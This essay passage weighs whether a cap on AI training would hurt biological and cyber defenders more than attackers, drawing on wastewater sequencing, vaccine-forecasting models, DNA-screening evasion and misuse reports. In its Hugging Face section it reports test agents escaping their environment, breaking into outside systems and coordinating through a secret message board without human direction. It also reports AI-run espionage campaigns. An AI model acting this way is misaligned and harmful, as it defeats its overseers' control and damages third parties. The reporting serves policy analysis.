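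The design was unusually easy because researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years. Designing against a less familiar virus might take much longer, and AI could then save more time. Still, a cap on AI weakens a biological defence only if a better model would speed up the slow steps of that defence, and most of those take place in laboratories, clinics and factories.

### From sewage to a public health warning

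Most wastewater testing uses PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. The laboratory therefore has to know what it is looking for. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a virus that nobody expected.

CASPER, a network of American laboratories, sequences genetic material in sewage from across the country. One of its main partners is SecureBio, a non-profit whose detection team was known until recently as the Nucleic Acid Observatory. Between December 2023 and December 2025, CASPER collected 1,206 samples at 27 sites in nine states, according to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026). The sewers at those sites serve about 13 million people, roughly 4% of the US population. Infected people shed many viruses whether or not they see a doctor, so the samples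 cover people whom clinics would miss.

Laboratory staff filter each sample, extract the genetic material and convert any RNA into DNA. A sequencing machine then produces billions of reads, which are the sequences of short DNA fragments, most of them 100 to 300 letters long.

Software compares the reads with databases of known organisms. In one large set of American wastewater data, 55% of reads matched bacteria, 2% matched viruses and 2% matched humans and other complex organisms. The other 41% matched nothing. Some of the unmatched reads could come from a new pathogen, but most probably come from harmless microbes that nobody has catalogued.

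The next step is to flag the few reads that deserve attention. A sequence that becomes more common every week may belong to a spreading infection. Software can also look for signs that somebody has altered a known virus. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses* describes a test of such a program on 35 billion pairs of reads. It raised 14 alerts. Eight came from errors in the sequencing process and five from gaps in the reference databases. In the last, the program had correctly detected an engineered virus, a harmless laboratory tool made from parts of HIV. On 25 billion pairs from another laboratory, the program raised 64 alerts, slightly too many for staff to check by hand. The team has kept the code private because the details could help someone avoid detection.

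Staff then check the flagged reads. If the signal looks real, they tell the local health department, which can look for patients, warn doctors and vaccinate people who were exposed.

A sample that CASPER's partners took from a large treatment plant near Chicago on 14 September 2025 contained measles virus. CIDRAP's *Detection of a single measles infection using untargeted ultra-deep metagenomic sequencing* reports that the virus apparently came from one unvaccinated child, in an area of more than a million people. PCR tests showed a close match between the child's virus and the virus in the sewage. The method was very sensitive, but the analysis was not ready until 3 October, too late to give a warning because the health department had already confirmed the child's infection in September.

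### METAGENE-1

The database searches in this process need no AI. In *METAGENE-1*, Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on them with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 trillion letters of genetic material from sewage in California, Missouri and elsewhere in the United States. It works much like a language model, but it predicts the next piece of a DNA sequence instead of the next piece of a sentence. Training used 32 H100 chips and, by the usual formula, about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP.

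In the main test, METAGENE-1 had to distinguish human-virus reads from other reads. The researchers used four datasets the model had not seen, each with 1,600 labelled examples for further training and 2,000 for testing. A score of 100 was perfect, and 0 was no better than guessing. METAGENE-1 averaged 93, and the much smaller DNABERT-2 came second with 88. Two models with 2.5 billion parameters came last, so size alone did not decide the result.

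The test shows little about whether METAGENE-1 would recognise a virus missing from existing databases. To label a read as a pathogen, the researchers checked that it matched known human viruses in two of these databases, so the model had to reproduce answers that conventional software had already found. This could still be useful if the model were faster or cheaper than that software.

A second test came closer to that problem. A sequence that METAGENE-1 predicts badly is unlike the sewage sequences it was trained on, so a high prediction error could serve as an alarm. Liu and colleagues tried this on 5,000 each of wastewater, human, mouse and random sequences. The model separated the wastewater sequences from the others well, scoring 0.91 to 0.94 out of 1. However, the wastewater sequences came from its own training data, which made the task easier. None of the other sequences came from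 a new virus, which would probably resemble its known relatives much more than random letters do.

The alarm would also have to be extraordinarily accurate. In a week when 1% of people catch Covid-19, the Nucleic Acid Observatory estimates that about one wastewater read in 7.7 million comes from the virus. A weekly run of 25 billion reads would then contain about

25 × 10⁹ ÷ (7.7 × 10⁶) ≈ 3,200

reads from the virus. A model that wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest would produce 250 million false alarms. Any practical system would need to combine the model's score with other evidence, such as whether the same sequence is becoming more common.

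### Frontier models as reviewers

Frontier models help most clearly later in the process, when people check the flagged reads. CASPER now produces so much data that even the small flagged share threatened to overwhelm SecureBio's experts. In a March update, SecureBio (2026) says it now gives the flagged reads to frontier models, along with notes from its own software, access to BLAST (a standard tool for searching genetic databases) and clear written criteria. The models handle the obvious cases and leave the rest to people.

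SecureBio says this has reduced the human workload by about 80%. The same staff could therefore check

1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5

times as many flagged reads, which matters a great deal to a small team that wants to sequence more. The figure is SecureBio's own, and it does not say how often the models dismiss something that an expert would have kept. An error of that kind could cost far more than the time saved.

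This is evidence that general models help with biological defence, which supports the opponents of limits. The update doesn't mention METAGENE-1, the narrow model built for the purpose, although a member of SecureBio's team helped to develop it. But SecureBio got this result with existing models, which it could keep using under a cap on new training. A stronger model might take over some of the remaining 20%, but it wouldn't provide more sewage samples or more money for sequencing.

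### How early the warning comes

The Nucleic Acid Observatory has used a simulation to estimate how many people would catch an engineered virus before the Observatory's detection program raised an alert. The simulation assumes that infected people shed the virus as they would the one that causes Covid-19, and that the laboratory sequences one batch a week.

| Pairs of reads each week | Cost of each run | Share infected before the alert, in the median case | Share exceeded in one case out of ten |
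|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | $13,000 | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 25 billion | $22,000 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The larger option would cost about $1.5 million a year. In an area of a million people, 2,000 would typically have been infected before the alert. That could be early enough to help, since most people would not yet have been exposed. The team warns that Covid-19 may be unusually easy to find in sewage, so other viruses might spread further before an alert. The team had also not yet tested the program on samples with an engineered virus added.

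The simplest way to get an earlier warning is to pay for more sequencing. In April 2025, the Nucleic Acid Observatory announced a grant of about $3.4 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, including $3.03 million to increase its sequencing to three of the larger runs every week. If all three runs covered the same area, and the benefit grew roughly in proportion to the amount of sequencing, the alert would come when about 0.07% of people had been infected.

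Better samples can help as well. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, explains that detection can depend less on whom a programme samples than on how much of the sample's genetic material comes from other microbes. Sewage from aircraft toilets looks promising because human viruses made up a much larger share of the sequencing reads, and because it comes from people who may be carrying infections between continents.

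Speed matters because infections multiply while the laboratory works. If infections double twice a week, the number after a delay of d days has grown by a factor of

2^(2d ÷ 7)

A fast-spreading outbreak would grow 43-fold in the 19 days of the Chicago case. CASPER's best time so far is seven days, for a measles sample taken on 9 March 2026. Such an outbreak would grow fourfold in that time. SecureBio thinks it can reach five days, and eventually three with a lot more investment. In three days, the outbreak would not quite double. Automated analysis accounts for some of the saving, but transport, sample preparation and more than a day on the sequencing machine would remain.

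CASPER has now detected measles 21 times, but SecureBio says that judging its reliability would also require knowing how many cases it missed in the same areas. An outside assessment on PREreview, a site where scientists review unpublished papers, describes a related study that sequenced 78 weekly samples very deeply. The study's measurements of the Covid-19 virus agreed only moderately with a precise form of PCR, and differences in the PCR results accounted for less than half of the variation in the sequencing measurements. But the study found H5N1 bird flu and an unexpected winter wave of influenza C, which a laboratory testing only for the usual viruses would have missed.

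Targeted tests have failed too. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* (Pray, Roguet and colleagues, 2026) describes two unrelated measles cases in Wisconsin. Wastewater testing found one before anyone reported it but missed the other, which was caused by a strain that accounted for about 5% to 10% of US cases in 2025, according to the American Hospital Association (2026). A modified laboratory procedure later improved detection of that strain without an AI model.

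Delays were longer with a new strain of mpox. According to SecureBio's *Metagenomics*, the outbreak began in September 2023, but scientists did not identify the strain until January 2024, and nobody published a validated PCR test until August. SecureBio argues that metagenomic sequencing would have avoided these delays. It might have in a city with a monitored sewer, but many places where new diseases emerge have neither sewers nor sequencing machines.

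Other systems search news reports instead of sewage. HealthMap, at Boston Children's Hospital, issued an automatic alert about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 30 December 2019. Human editors at ProMED, an email service for disease specialists, sent a more detailed alert the same night. Searching the news is cheap and covers far more of the world than sequencing, but it works only after doctors have noticed something and somebody has reported it. Neither alert was enough to stop the pandemic, because governments took weeks to act.

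### Forecasting how a virus will change

Vaccine makers want to know which mutations a virus is likely to develop. *Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape* (Thadani, Gurev and colleagues, 2023) presents EVEscape, a system for predicting which mutations let a virus avoid antibodies. It multiplies three estimated probabilities: that the mutated virus still functions, that the mutation is somewhere antibodies can reach, and that it disrupts antibody binding.

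EVEscape multiplies the three probabilities, so a mutation needs a reasonable score on each to score well overall. A mutation with scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 gets 0.2. One that antibodies could hardly recognise but that almost certainly ruins the virus might score 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9, which gives about 0.008.

The researchers trained EVEscape only on data from before 2020, then compared its predictions with the mutations that appeared during the pandemic in the part of the virus's spike protein that attaches to human cells. By May 2023, half of the mutations that EVEscape ranked in its top tenth had appeared in the wild. The figure was 46% for laboratory experiments that used antibodies and blood samples collected up to 17 months into the pandemic, and 24% for an earlier computer model.

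So EVEscape could have given vaccine makers a useful list before the experiments were possible. But only 3% of its top predictions had appeared by December 2020, so a manufacturer would have had to choose among many mutations that were still years away. The list also doesn't show which combination of mutations will take over.

*A systematic evaluation of the language-of-viral-escape model using multiple machine learning frameworks* (Allman, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) independently compared EVEscape with a method that treats proteins as a kind of language. The language method had performed well in its original test on 28 mutations, but it did not reliably pick out escape mutations in a much larger set. EVEscape did well in several cases.

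*Forecasting viral antigenic evolution from phylogenetic trees* (Specht, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest system, antiGen, which learns from a virus's family tree which mutations tend to follow which others. It has about half a million parameters, roughly 14,000 times fewer than METAGENE-1. Using data up to January 2023, it outperformed every method it was compared with at forecasting later changes in the same part of the spike protein. It also ranked six of the seven mutations on the path to KP.3, a variant that spread widely in 2024, in its top tenth. These results come from the developers' own preprint.

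antiGen needs a lot of surveillance data. With the 28,622 virus sequences available at the start of April 2020, a simple statistical model did better, and for the most common new mutations this was still true, in one version of the test, with data up to January 2021. A forecast would be most valuable at the start of a pandemic, when laboratories have had the least time to collect sequences. A larger model trained on many viruses may help with this. Specht and colleagues improved their forecasts by adding ESM-2, a general model of proteins, and training it on 27 viruses together. *Unveiling the ghost*, a review of machine learning in virology, also sees promise in such models, because most viruses have too little data of their own. ESM-2 is general only in the sense that it covers many proteins, and a cap aimed at general-purpose AI might not affect it.

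### Designing vaccines and antibodies

The group behind EVEscape has also applied its methods to vaccine design. AZoLifeSciences' *Scientists Use AI to Predict Future Viruses and Design Better Vaccines* (2025) describes EVE-Vax, which designs spike proteins like those of variants that have not yet appeared. Laboratories can use the designs to check whether a vaccine would still work against such variants. The researchers say that they could have predicted that the virus would largely escape the Omicron booster, and that they could cheaply make hundreds of new spike proteins for vaccine development.

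This could save much more than two days. A manufacturer that learned early that its booster would fail could choose a better one before starting trials and avoid losing months on the wrong product. Running the trials and filling and shipping the vials would still take as long as before.

General models have also contributed to antibody design. In 2025, Kyle Swanson and colleagues at Stanford described a "virtual lab" in which several copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o played different scientists, with a human giving broad guidance. The copies chose and combined existing narrow tools, including a version of the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and designed 92 nanobodies (small antibodies) against recent Covid-19 variants. In laboratory tests, two of the nanobodies bound better to a recent variant while still binding strongly to the original virus.

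That is a measurable contribution from a general model, though narrow tools predicted the protein structures. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a cap adopted now would not take this ability away. To become a medicine, a nanobody that binds well in a dish must also survive in the body, cause no serious side effects and work in patients, and most candidate drugs fail at some stage. Better models could raise the success rate by proposing better candidates, and a cap might deprive patients of those gains, but proving this would take years of trials.

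Some vaccines don't exist for reasons that AI can do little about. In May 2026, Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the best-known Ebola virus, caused an outbreak in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Scientists identified it in 2007, but it still has no licensed vaccine or treatment (Kayiwa et al., Emerging Infectious Diseases, 2026). Outbreaks are rare and affect poor countries, so companies have little prospect of profit and few chances to run a trial. A government could pay for the trials and a stockpile without waiting for a better AI model.

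Vaccines take much longer to develop than software patches, so discovering weaknesses is also more dangerous in biology. A list of likely escape mutations helps vaccine makers, but an attacker could use it too, long before a new vaccine was ready. Searching for weaknesses and publishing them is therefore often a bad policy for pathogens, even though it works fairly well for software once a patch is ready.

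### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists who need a particular piece of DNA usually order it from a company that makes DNA. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences, so that staff can investigate any match before making the DNA. Screening protects people without requiring a vaccine, because it stops an attacker from getting the material.

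A project led by Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, found a weakness in this defence. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used freely available AI tools to redesign toxic and other hazardous proteins, aiming to change each protein's sequence while keeping the structure that makes it dangerous. They produced more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The screening programs did not reliably catch them.

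The researchers used computer predictions to judge which variants were likely to work, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. But a screening company can't safely assume they would all have failed.

The repair proceeded much like the private disclosure of a software flaw. The team worked quietly with the industry for ten months and distributed a patch to DNA companies around the world before publishing in October 2025, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. The patched programs caught on average 97% of the variants most likely to have kept their function.

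This is the only biological defence here that defenders could repair almost like a browser, because the weak point was software. The patch also had to reach only DNA companies and their software suppliers, not millions of users. But it does nothing about orders placed with a company that doesn't screen. Governments could require every company to screen orders, which would probably protect people more than further improving the programs that careful companies already use.

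The central finding did not involve a frontier model. The tools that caused the problem were narrow and already public, and the screening companies fixed their programs without waiting for a new general model. A cap on general models would have changed little about either the weakness or the repair. The companies may later need better AI to recognise proteins that look nothing like their natural relatives, but that seems more likely to come from specialised protein models than from general ones.

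### A trial with 153 novices

Opponents and supporters of limits also disagree about how much AI would help an attacker make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the best public experiment on this, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet.

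The participants had to teach themselves tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use. The models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ran without the usual filters for dangerous biological requests. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

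Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though this could also have been chance. The group with AI also got further through most of the individual steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

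The models were good at step-by-step instructions but often wrong about which DNA sequences and materials to use. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone.

The trial was also too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. The result rules out an enormous benefit for novices using those models, but the benefit could still be large enough to be worrying.

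The trial also predates several stronger generations of models. It ran from June to August 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only partway through. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, particularly if someone adds specialised tools or laboratory automation. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials in secret, which would be hard for a real attacker.

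The trial suggests that novices with mid-2025 models added little to A, the extra harm from attackers in the inequality D > s × A. It gives much less information about trained biologists. AI has helped experts more than it helped the trial's volunteers, and Hong and colleagues suggest this may be because experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Most people who work on vaccines and biosurveillance are experts, so defenders may get more from the same model than an amateur attacker would, though a government weapons programme would also have experts.

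## Whether a cap would hold attackers back too

Opponents of a cap assume that it would hold back defenders but not attackers. In the inequality D > s × A, this means that s, the share of attackers' extra harm that the limit prevents, is close to zero. The value of s depends on where attackers get their models. Criminals mostly rent or download models that others trained, while a few states can train their own. In July 2026, AI agents also broke into a company with no human attacker behind them.

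### Attackers who use public models

The clearest criminal case is in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May. It describes criminals who planned to attack many organisations at once through a zero-day in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The flaw let anyone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

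Google is highly confident that an AI model helped to find and exploit this flaw, but it bases this on the style of the attackers' code, which was full of textbook explanations and included an invented severity score. Google doesn't believe the attackers used its own model, Gemini, and it doesn't name another. The attackers may have used an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw, or a commercial one, whose developer could have closed their account.

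The flaw was a logic error. A programmer had written an exception that contradicted the login rule, and a fuzzer would probably have missed it because it caused no crash. Google says frontier models are good at spotting such contradictions because they can work out what the programmer intended. If so, better general models will let criminals find flaws that their older tools could not.

Attackers also use commercial models to run whole operations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group the company believes worked for the Chinese state used its programming assistant, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important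 decisions in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned the accounts it identified over the next ten days.

Within a year, criminals and lone activists were working in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data for ransom, went from first access to bulk theft at a software company within hours. In another, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month, using only stolen access keys to run Claude.

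These attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no attacks that used its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, though somebody tried to copy one of them. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. A cap adopted now would stop developers from training the stronger models that criminals are trying to reach, but it would not stop anyone from repeating the attacks that succeeded, because the models behind them already exist.

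Anthropic and Google mainly see misuse of their own services. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private machine doesn't appear in their records, so the published cases probably understate the use of these models. SecurityBrief Asia, reporting on Google's later research, says that attackers use both hosted and open-weight models to look for flaws and write malware. Google had not yet seen attackers run the whole process against real targets, from finding a zero-day to exploiting it, without human help. But attackers have automated other crimes. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), one thief's agents compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours.

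Attackers could also keep improving under a cap. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. It concluded that what now distinguishes the most dangerous users is no longer their technical skill but how well they orchestrate AI tools. Criminals can build better software around an old model, just as defenders can get more from small models with good tools.

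### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how long criminals have to wait before they can download a model as capable as the best ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private.

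AISI tested open-weight models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking apart a program without its source code. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best models, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

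The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated attack, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest models for cyber work.

A shorter lag gives defenders less time to repair flaws before attackers can find them. In the simple model of a head start, with defenders repairing flaws at a rate of 0.1 a month, 45% are still open after eight months, the middle of the old range. After five and a half months, the middle of the new one, the share is

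e^(−0.1 × 5.5) ≈ 58%

AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had measured. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July, was an early test. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined it in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

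| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in the simulated attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, out of 41, that the model used to run code of its choice | not given | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 finished the simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models finished it six and seven times. The simulated network had no defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The security company Irregular reached a similar view in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It found Kimi K3 much more reliable in long attacks than earlier open-weight models, but the model solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges.

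UK AISI and CAISI don't convert these results into a lag in months. Mythos Preview had appeared only in April, so a large gap in July fits a lag of 4 to 7 months or a much longer one.

Once a developer has published a model, criminals can copy it, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody is watching. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits during the tests, so criminals would have little need to remove them. Cost won't deter many criminals either. AISI estimated that a long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

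Attackers therefore have at least the capability of the best published models. A cap can't reduce that capability, but it can stop it from rising much further, because a substantially stronger open-weight model would generally need new training. Without a cap, it keeps rising, some months behind the frontier.

### States with their own developers

China is the main example of a state whose companies can train strong models. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far. It was behind the leading American models, but CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were developing models of this class.

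Hackers linked to China have gone to some trouble to use American models. Google's analysts describe one such group that used software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, and another that tried to automate signing up for and cancelling premium accounts. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits. Anthropic stopped a Russian espionage operation that used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it.

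If American developers stopped at a cap, these groups would miss out on stronger American models they might otherwise have rented. North Korea, which has no comparable developer, would lose more than China, whose hackers could turn to Chinese models. A limit on American models would therefore have some effect on foreign states, at least for the first few months, contrary to the argument that it would leave them untouched.

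The loss could last longer if Chinese developers depend on American models for training. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic has accused Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models by distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 fell so far short on exploits. A developer that relies on copying would slow down once there was nothing newer to copy. But the accusation comes from a competitor, and a company that can train a model as good as Kimi K3 can presumably also do its own research.

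### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. The agents got out of their test environment, compromised OpenAI's internal research systems and broke into Hugging Face. Underhill (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* that most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

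Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents also got into other outside systems. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments.

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July. They produced a 91-page analysis of how the agents worked together through a secret message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

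OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". No criminal had rented the main model, and no rival state had trained it. The attack happened even though the public never had access to the model. The incident shows that a developer can create a new attacker while testing what its model can do.

For threats of this kind, s is close to 1 if everyone keeps to the cap, because agents can't escape if nobody trains the stronger model they would run on. The usual objection to a cap, that someone else will soon have the capability anyway, applies here only if they also lose control of it.

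A cap adopted after July 2026 wouldn't remove the models involved, though, and OpenAI could make the same mistake with them again. Better isolation and closer monitoring would reduce that risk without limiting training. OpenAI says it will need both, and may also have to pace its models' capabilities so that its safeguards stay ahead of them. The incident is a strong reason to count developers' own models among the possible attackers, but it doesn't show whether a cap or better security would have fewer drawbacks as a remedy.

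### Four cases of compliance

How much a cap holds attackers back also depends on who obeys it. Suppose a cap freezes models at the level of today's best, and anyone not bound by it keeps improving at the present pace. Suppose also that criminals using open-weight models and a rival state both start six months behind, which is within AISI's range. The table shows the best model each side would have after two years, measured in months of progress beyond today's frontier.

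| | Criminals | Rival state | Defenders with the best access |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 18 | 18 | 24 |
| Cap on the leading country only | 18 | 18 | 0, or 18 if they use foreign models |
| Worldwide cap that everyone keeps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worldwide cap that the rival state breaks in secret | 0 | up to 18 | 0 |

With no cap, defenders who get the newest models first keep a six-month lead for as long as attackers' access lags. That lead is very useful to a browser maker that repairs its flaws in weeks, but it doesn't help a business that never installs updates and faces criminals whose models improve every month. The lead also depends on developers keeping control of their own agents, which OpenAI failed to do.

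If only the leading country adopts a cap, its defenders lose their lead in about six months, and foreign developers then overtake them. This could take longer if those developers have relied on distillation. If the foreign developers keep publishing their models, a hospital in the capped country can download the same model as the criminals, provided its own government allows it. The hospital would be worse off than without a cap but not helpless. If the foreign developers stop publishing once they lead, criminals lose their supply of better open-weight models, and the foreign state gains most because it may have the strongest model to itself. The claim that a cap disarms defenders is then largely right about attacks by that state.

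A worldwide cap that everyone keeps makes almost no difference to criminals for the first six months, because open-weight developers would still be catching up with models that already exist. Defenders lose their lead during that time. The benefit comes later. Without a cap, each month of progress brings more flaws within criminals' reach, and if these batches stay about the same size, new flaws replace the ones that defenders repair. Under the cap, the supply stops after about six months. If defenders repair the remaining flaws at a rate r per month, the number halves every

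ln 2 ÷ r months

At a rate of 0.1, the number halves in about seven months. At 0.03, roughly the rate for the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported, halving takes 23 months. Defenders would therefore wait between 1 and 2.5 years from the start of the cap for the number to halve, so a short pause would do little for slow organisations.

This calculation leaves out new flaws in new code, and it favours the cap by assuming that better models would keep finding more flaws indefinitely. If the next two generations of models could find nearly all the flaws, and software developers repaired them, the cap would stop defenders shortly before they could make software much safer. The calculation also assumes that the cap lets weaker AI developers catch up. They couldn't under a ceiling as low as MIRI's, so defenders with access to today's best models would keep their lead for longer.

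If one state secretly breaks the worldwide cap, the gain goes mainly to that state. It could use a stronger model for espionage or sabotage, but it couldn't publish the model or sell access without revealing that it had cheated. A ransomware gang threatening a hospital would still be using an old model. Cheating therefore doesn't bring s back to zero. If the cheating state would have caused a fifth of the extra harm, and the cap stops the rest, s is 0.8. A power company or a defence ministry might reasonably care most about the remaining fifth.

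The state would also have to do its own research in secret, with no stronger foreign model to copy, and it would need enough chips. In six months, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed would perform

10⁴ × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (1.6 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about 60 times MIRI's ceiling, but only about one and a half times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Unless the state had much better training methods, its model would probably not beat the ones defenders already have. To reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same six months, the state would need about 160,000 chips, and a site that large is far harder to hide. A smaller site would be enough if the state had more time or learned to train with less computation, so inspectors would have more to look for each year the cap lasted.

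## Whether a cap could exempt narrow systems

Most AI for watching or predicting viruses is narrow, while the best AI for finding software flaws is general. A cap that exempted narrow systems could therefore have almost no effect on a laboratory that tracks viruses in wastewater, yet keep a browser maker from getting its next tool for finding flaws. The size of the difference would depend on the level of the cap and on whether inspectors could tell a narrow system from a general one.

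### What the proposals would permit

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but the coalition's technical body can exempt projects and let them exceed the cap under supervision. The exemption clause lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe by the Director ...", who heads the body.

Computer security isn't on the list of exceptions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes these as runs for "narrow safety or medical purposes", and "safety" there probably means keeping AI under control. A vaccine designer could apply under a named heading, but a team building a tool that finds software bugs would have to persuade the Director-General that the tool is safe even though attackers would want it too.

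The treaty is more generous to existing models. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, people may keep using models from before the treaty, however much compute went into them, and may train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. The original training doesn't count towards that allowance, so defenders could update DeepSeek-R1 even though it is four times over the cap. For a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, the allowance covers

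10²³ ÷ (6 × 405 × 10⁹) ≈ 41 billion tokens

At ten tokens a line, a program with 30 million lines of code is only 0.3 billion tokens, so an old model could learn about a lot of new software within the limit. But the limit applies to each run, and the treaty's definitions don't mention adding runs together. Unless negotiators fix this, a developer could keep improving an old model in steps too small to need approval.

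Aguirre's cap, by contrast, makes no exception for narrow systems. Keep the Future Human's *Chapter 8* proposes "a hard limit on the total compute going into any AI model output", starting at 10²⁷ FLOP. Below that limit, narrow systems would face lighter rules. Under Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a developer would not need permission to train a system that is strong in only one of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers of narrow systems could also be exempt from strict liability, which would make developers of the most dangerous AI pay for harm even if they were not at fault.

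PauseAI would forbid general models more powerful than GPT-4 until their developers can guarantee safety. It counts a model as more powerful if it has over 10¹² parameters, took over 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or is expected to be more capable than GPT-4. GPT-4 itself exceeds the compute limit, because it took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. PauseAI's 2025 text uses a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, instead of the comparison with GPT-4.

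Both texts say the rule "does not target narrow AI systems", such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, but neither defines "narrow". The 2025 text also defines a general model partly by its size, so a cancer scanner trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would count as general under that definition but be exempt under the next sentence.

| | MIRI's draft treaty | Aguirre | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new training above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP, 10¹² parameters or a level of ability |
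| Approval or registration from | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 1 billion parameters |
| Narrow systems | Exceptions case by case, even above the cap | Lighter rules below the cap, no exception above it | Outside the ban, but not defined |
| Existing models | Stay in use | Stay in use if under the limit | No separate rule |
| Further training of existing models | Up to 10²³ FLOP a run | Until the total reaches 10²⁷ FLOP | No separate rule |
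| Running models | In monitored sites if they need more than 16 H100s | Up to 10²⁰ operations a second | An agency approves deployments |

The EU's AI Act also uses 10²⁵ FLOP, but there the number triggers extra duties and forbids nothing.

### Real systems against three caps

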